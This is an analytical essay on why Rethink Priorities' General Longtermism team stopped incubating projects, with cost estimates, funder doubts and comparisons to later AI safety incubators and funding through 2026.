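The team did not publish a cost per launch, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If a year of one person's work cost the same in 2023 as in 2022, then 2.5 FTE-years cost about $398,000. Adding the $65,000 in starting money gives roughly $460,000. Including the advocacy project's 0.4 FTE-years raises the total to about $525,000, or about $260,000 per launch if that project counts as a second launch.

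The yearly cost per person includes overhead, so it may look high for a junior team. A commenter on Manifund was surprised that five months of a research fellow's time might cost $61,000, or about $146,000 a year.

A rate based on one launch is very uncertain. If launches happen at random, at a steady average rate, a standard 95% interval around Snodin's figure runs from one launch every 20 years to 11 launches a year for a team of five. The second launch might have been cheaper, because the team already had its list of ideas and knew how to run a search, or more expensive, if the team had already used its best idea. If Joseph and Saxena never began, the team spent about $400,000 on staff without launching any outside project.

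Even an exact price would be a poor measure of impact. Zhang deliberately described the 2022 projects as "outputs and outcomes", because nearly all of any benefit would come later and require much more work. Condor Camp counted as one launch in 2022, and then needed almost $1 million from other people. A pilot that ends after four months or a project that does harm also counts as one launch.

A better measure for the policy-careers project would be the number of people who entered useful policy jobs and would not have done so without it. The team's work and the starting money would come to about $23,000 per person if there were 20 such people, and about $230,000 if there were two. Any spending after the pilot would raise either figure.

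## Why did it stop, and have its reasons held up since?

In December 2023, shortly before the founders of the policy-careers project were due to start, Snodin announced that the team would stop incubating projects. He was giving his own views, most of which he described as low-confidence, and he warned that colleagues might disagree. He was also stepping back from his own role, but said this was not a reason for the decision. His main reasons were that money was harder to get than he had expected, that AI projects were hard for this team to incubate, and that strong founders were scarcer than he had hoped.

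### A shortage of money, or of confidence in the team?

Snodin already knew that the collapse of FTX had shrunk the movement's funds, but he had not expected the remaining funders to be so demanding, so slow to decide, or so sceptical of incubation. The shortage of money also made founding new projects less valuable. A good new project adds to what already exists if money is plentiful, but otherwise it takes a grant that another project would have had, and the gain is only the difference in value between the two.

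The funders he spoke to admitted that they had not thought very deeply about incubation, but they had four doubts:

- A lack of projects might not be the main problem, and helping existing ones do better might matter more.
- Founders might do better with their own ideas than with ideas someone hands them.
- The team's experience did not make it an especially convincing incubator.
- The hardest part might be finding really strong founders, and it was unclear that the team would be especially good at this.

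The doubts about extra projects and second-hand ideas apply to any incubator that chooses the idea first. The doubts about experience and finding founders concerned this team, whose members had worked on existential risk for between one and five years. A richer funder might have cared less about these doubts, but they would have remained.

The team's two requests on Manifund give some idea of what it could not easily pay for. Rethink Priorities asked for money for the founder-in-residence trial in one and for a temporary research fellow in the other. The fellow's salary for five months was $28,750, less than half of the $61,000 under discussion. Snodin explained that the rest would cover taxes, travel, equipment, management and operations, and a reserve so that a good fellow could stay longer.

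It is unclear whether either request raised money, though the founder-in-residence trial never took place. Snodin wrote that funding for such structured programmes seemed very hard to find, but that the team had not approached every possible funder before changing its plans.

Other new organisations did raise money that year. Apollo Research, which Rethink Priorities sponsored, launched in May 2023 with eight people. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Apollo received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and then $335,000 from three Manifund grantmakers between August and December. It has since grown to about forty people. Manifund picked Apollo as a success story, so it is weak evidence about the average applicant. But it does show that funders would support a new AI safety organisation in 2023 if they believed in the people running it. Snodin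 was asking them to fund a search that might find such people, which is harder to raise money for.

### Were AI projects a bad fit?

Snodin still thought the team had been right to specialise in AI. But AI projects often had no product to sell and no quick way to tell whether they were working, so ordinary business experience was less useful. Founders needed to know the field and the people in it. They also needed a strong motivation to reduce extreme risks, because a badly run project could easily do more harm than good. These requirements excluded many of the experienced entrepreneurs new to effective altruism whom the team had hoped to recruit. The team was also less knowledgeable about AI risk, relative to others in the field, than about subjects such as helping civilisation survive a disaster.

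Some of the ideas did not need founders. If a new research agenda looked promising, for instance, it often made sense to persuade an existing group to take it up. One commenter said this matched their experience. They argued that people with incubation skills could start projects faster inside large think tanks, which already have the money, contacts, expertise and reputation that a small new team must build.

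The timing of the team's own projects fits this argument, since its in-house advocacy project began about seven months before the project for outside founders was due to start. However, a new organisation can use another's infrastructure and stay independent, as Apollo did when it used Rethink Priorities' administration.

The team roughly agreed with the commenter. Snodin said that while it decided what to do next, it would consider running important projects itself and would no longer look for outside founders by default. Some former members had already moved into AI governance. Rethink Priorities reported that O'Brien had joined its AI governance team and that Räuker was working on how researchers in that field share their results. Rethink Priorities has since recruited analysts for a new AI Strategy Team, which Kieran Greig described as doing applied strategy and research to reduce existential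 risks from AI and secure its benefits.

### Were there too few founders?

Another reader thought founding an organisation for AI policy research and advocacy was an obvious choice, and asked how many other ideas were nearly as good. Snodin replied that there were probably lots of great projects to start, given well-suited founders and support for them, but that "well-suited" might be a high bar. On this view, the number of good new organisations depends mainly on the supply of founders, which he had the least evidence about.

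The team's one full search had found few candidates with the right knowledge, and sources of leads such as 80,000 Hours had suggested fewer compelling people than Snodin expected. But he said he was especially unsure about this shortage as a reason for stopping, and acknowledged that the lack of financial security might have put off the most experienced people.

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project provides better evidence, because it had already tested several ways of finding founders before the team existed. It ran from April 2020 to May 2021 with funding from Open Philanthropy and used about two FTE-years and $300,000. More than 250 people who saw themselves as current or possible longtermist founders answered its survey. Fewer than 25 had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermism.

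The project then ran a ten-week, part-time fellowship for ten people that cost about $80,000. The fellows formed seven teams, each of which could ask for up to $100,000 at the end. Five teams asked, three received offers, and one person accepted $53,000 for six months of research into practical ways to protect people and make them more productive.

In another trial, the staff started with 15 ideas and found a respected adviser for each. They approached 50 possible founders, and about a quarter applied. This partly answers the funders' worry about second-hand ideas, since plenty of people were willing to consider one. The weak point was the ideas themselves, only one of which reached the stage where its adviser assessed candidates. The others stalled because the adviser lost enthusiasm, the idea needed more work, or the project could not promise enough support.

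The project closed mainly because one of its three leaders took another job, one went to graduate school, and the third did not want to continue alone. One of them had also become unsure of the project's value. They concluded that somebody should probably be doing this work, but that it was "incredibly difficult" and they may not have had the right background for it. They advised against another general longtermist incubator, and against one for AI or biosecurity led by people without experience in that field. The General Longtermism team had both problems, because it started with a general remit in 2022 and then specialised in a field where it had limited experience.

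A commenter thought the emphasis on experience was overdone, since most founders of GiveWell and other successful organisations in the movement had not founded one before. One of the project's leaders agreed that an incubator should fix the shortage of experienced founders, but said that few people were ready to start something substantial straight away. The commenter's examples are a fair defence of new founders but a weaker defence of an inexperienced incubator, which has to judge and advise on other people's plans.

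Both efforts found few people who combined entrepreneurial skill with knowledge of the field, and learned that the ideas on a list needed much more work than they first appeared to. The two efforts had different staff and plans, and the earlier one took place when the movement's funds were growing, so these difficulties can't be blamed on the bad year for funding, or on the team alone.

### Advice to the next incubator

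Snodin described the team he would like to see do this work. It would already have incubated or founded several successful projects, and would have good contacts in the field and enough expertise to think of good ideas itself. It would also have strong backing from wealthy funders, a talent for attracting and judging founders, and enough conviction to withstand a lot of scepticism. He did not think all of this was necessary, but his own team had lacked most of it. His team had collected most of its ideas from other people and had little money to offer.

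He often advised people who wanted to start an incubator to found something else first. Doing so would help them give better advice and attract founders and funders, and it might teach them about a particular field. This is sensible, but founding one project may not be enough. Snodin and Araujo had each co-founded one, and funders were still unconvinced by the team's experience.

Snodin also listed five approaches that the team had not tried and that he thought worth testing:

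- training a cohort of potential founders together and letting them try out possible partners, as Charity Entrepreneurship does
- putting much more effort into finding and persuading a few outstanding people to take on an idea
- finding the person first and designing a project around them
- hiring founders in residence
- recruiting conventional entrepreneurs and helping them to work with the effective altruism movement

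### Did the money come back?

Snodin predicted that funding for projects on AI risk would improve significantly in one to two years, which means by about the end of 2025. He thought this was another reason for a would-be incubator to found something in the meantime.

Total funding did grow. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave away over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). This was its highest annual total and over 50% more than the year before. The UK's AI Security Institute launched an international fund for alignment research in July 2025 with over £15 million. The fund has since grown to £27 million and announced its first 60 grants. By September 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

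Much more money may follow. The AI company Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety rather than to causes such as global health.

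It is less clear that a new project needing $65,000 is much better off. There is a lot of money, but few people who can judge applications. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff at Coefficient Giving appealed for more colleagues and said they had extended a deadline because too few people had applied. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) argued that established funders are best suited to making large grants and funding people they already know, and that many small or early projects fall below their threshold. It also promoted a database meant to fill that gap, which was a reason to emphasise the gap. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists an organisation that began making fast grants to new projects that year, but warns of possible delays at an older fund that gives $5,000 to $200,000.

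Snodin was right about the overall direction. But his team had struggled with funders' opinion of incubation as well as their budgets, and a larger funding total does not show that this opinion has changed. The incubators that opened after 2023 are better evidence of whether it has.

### What later incubators did differently

Charity Entrepreneurship did not apply its own method to AI. *CE: Rigorously prioritizing the top health security (biosecurity) ideas* (Charity Entrepreneurship, 2023) describes how the organization narrowed nearly 200 ideas to two recommendations, one on new antibiotics and one on dangerous biological research. It did not expect to take on another field overlapping with existential risk soon, because it first wanted to see how the resulting charities fared. Its staff also tended to distrust projects with no clear way to measure their impact, and many AI safety projects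 have none.

Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organisations, tried running a cohort instead. Its London pilot in winter 2024–25 included eleven organisations, working on subjects such as tamper-proof hardware, whistleblower protection and automating safety research. The programme accepted companies as well as charities, and many of the founders already had a background in the field. It also had its own donor network. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety seed funding network* describes contributions of about $50,000 to $300,000 for new non-profit teams, a kind of help that Snodin's team could not arrange.

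The eleven participants should not all be counted as launches by Catalyze. Catalyze Impact noted that the hardware company, TamperSec, had been working full-time since September 2024 and had three other backers. One of those backers, Impact Academy, was already running an incubation pilot when one of its staff asked Snodin for advice in 2023.

In the *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*, Catalyze also set a demanding target of at least 30% of the organisations each raising more than $1 million within a year. With eleven organisations, that means at least four. At least seven initially asked for $700,000 or less, so either all the others had to raise more than $1 million or some of these had to raise more than they had asked for. Some organisations received early funding, but it is unclear whether four reached $1 million. The incubator was still growing in autumn 2025,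 when Catalyze Impact advertised for two full-time staff to lead its programmes and find founders.

The Future of Life Foundation, which Snodin had mentioned to the same questioner, stayed closer to his team's original method. It chose an idea, a trust that would share the profits of advanced AI among everyone on earth, and then looked for a founder. In *EOI: Project Lead / Founder – Windfall Trust*, the Future of Life Foundation (2024) offered the founder a job at the foundation until the new organisation could employ them, with research and administrative help and "significant funding runway". It expected to find the founder by approaching people directly and published the advertisement only in case that failed. The offer paired an idea chosen in advance with much of the security of a founder in residence, a combination Snodin's team had never had the money to test.

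BlueDot, a non-profit best known for its courses on AI safety, sought out the conventional entrepreneurs whom Snodin had come to consider unsuitable, but taught them about the field first. It reported that a course on AI strategy, launched alongside a $1 million fund, had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier ventures. BlueDot invited a handful of them to work on their ideas in person, and said this had helped them launch new AI safety companies, though it did not say how many. By then it had made $130,000 in grants, for a tool to support AI insurance and for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

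BlueDot also ran a project-first experiment on stockpiles of protective equipment for pandemics, a subject close to one of Buhl's speedruns. Before recruiting anyone, its staff spent three weeks on the subject and interviewed more than 50 experts, far more work than went into a speedrun. Buhl had seen the presence of better-qualified groups as a reason to stay out. But BlueDot knew of fewer than ten people working on the problem full-time, and thought the field was tiny for a job that might cost $1 billion to $20 billion in North America alone. It also asked at the outset who would pay, which the Rethink Priorities team's scoring criteria did not cover.

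More programmes have followed. Talos Network is testing an incubator for AI policy organisations in Europe, and Manifund has helped organise a three-month programme for software start-ups. The people who run and fund such programmes evidently still think incubation can work.

Mike McCormick has reported the largest result. The team had hoped to supply his group of entrepreneurs with ideas in 2023, and that year he founded Halcyon Futures, which combines a non-profit and a venture capital firm. In Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* (2026), he says that in two years it helped founders launch more than 20 organisations and companies and raise over $300 million in further funding. McCormick had much of what Snodin thought an incubator needed. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* describes him as a former partner at a venture capital firm managing more than $1 billion and an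 early investor in several very successful companies.

If Halcyon's figures are roughly right, capable founders were easier to find than Snodin's one search suggested, at least for someone with capital and a wide network. But the figures are McCormick's own, and they include companies that could attract ordinary investors, unlike a university programme for policy careers. They also do not show how many of the organisations are still running, or whether one or two companies raised most of the $300 million.
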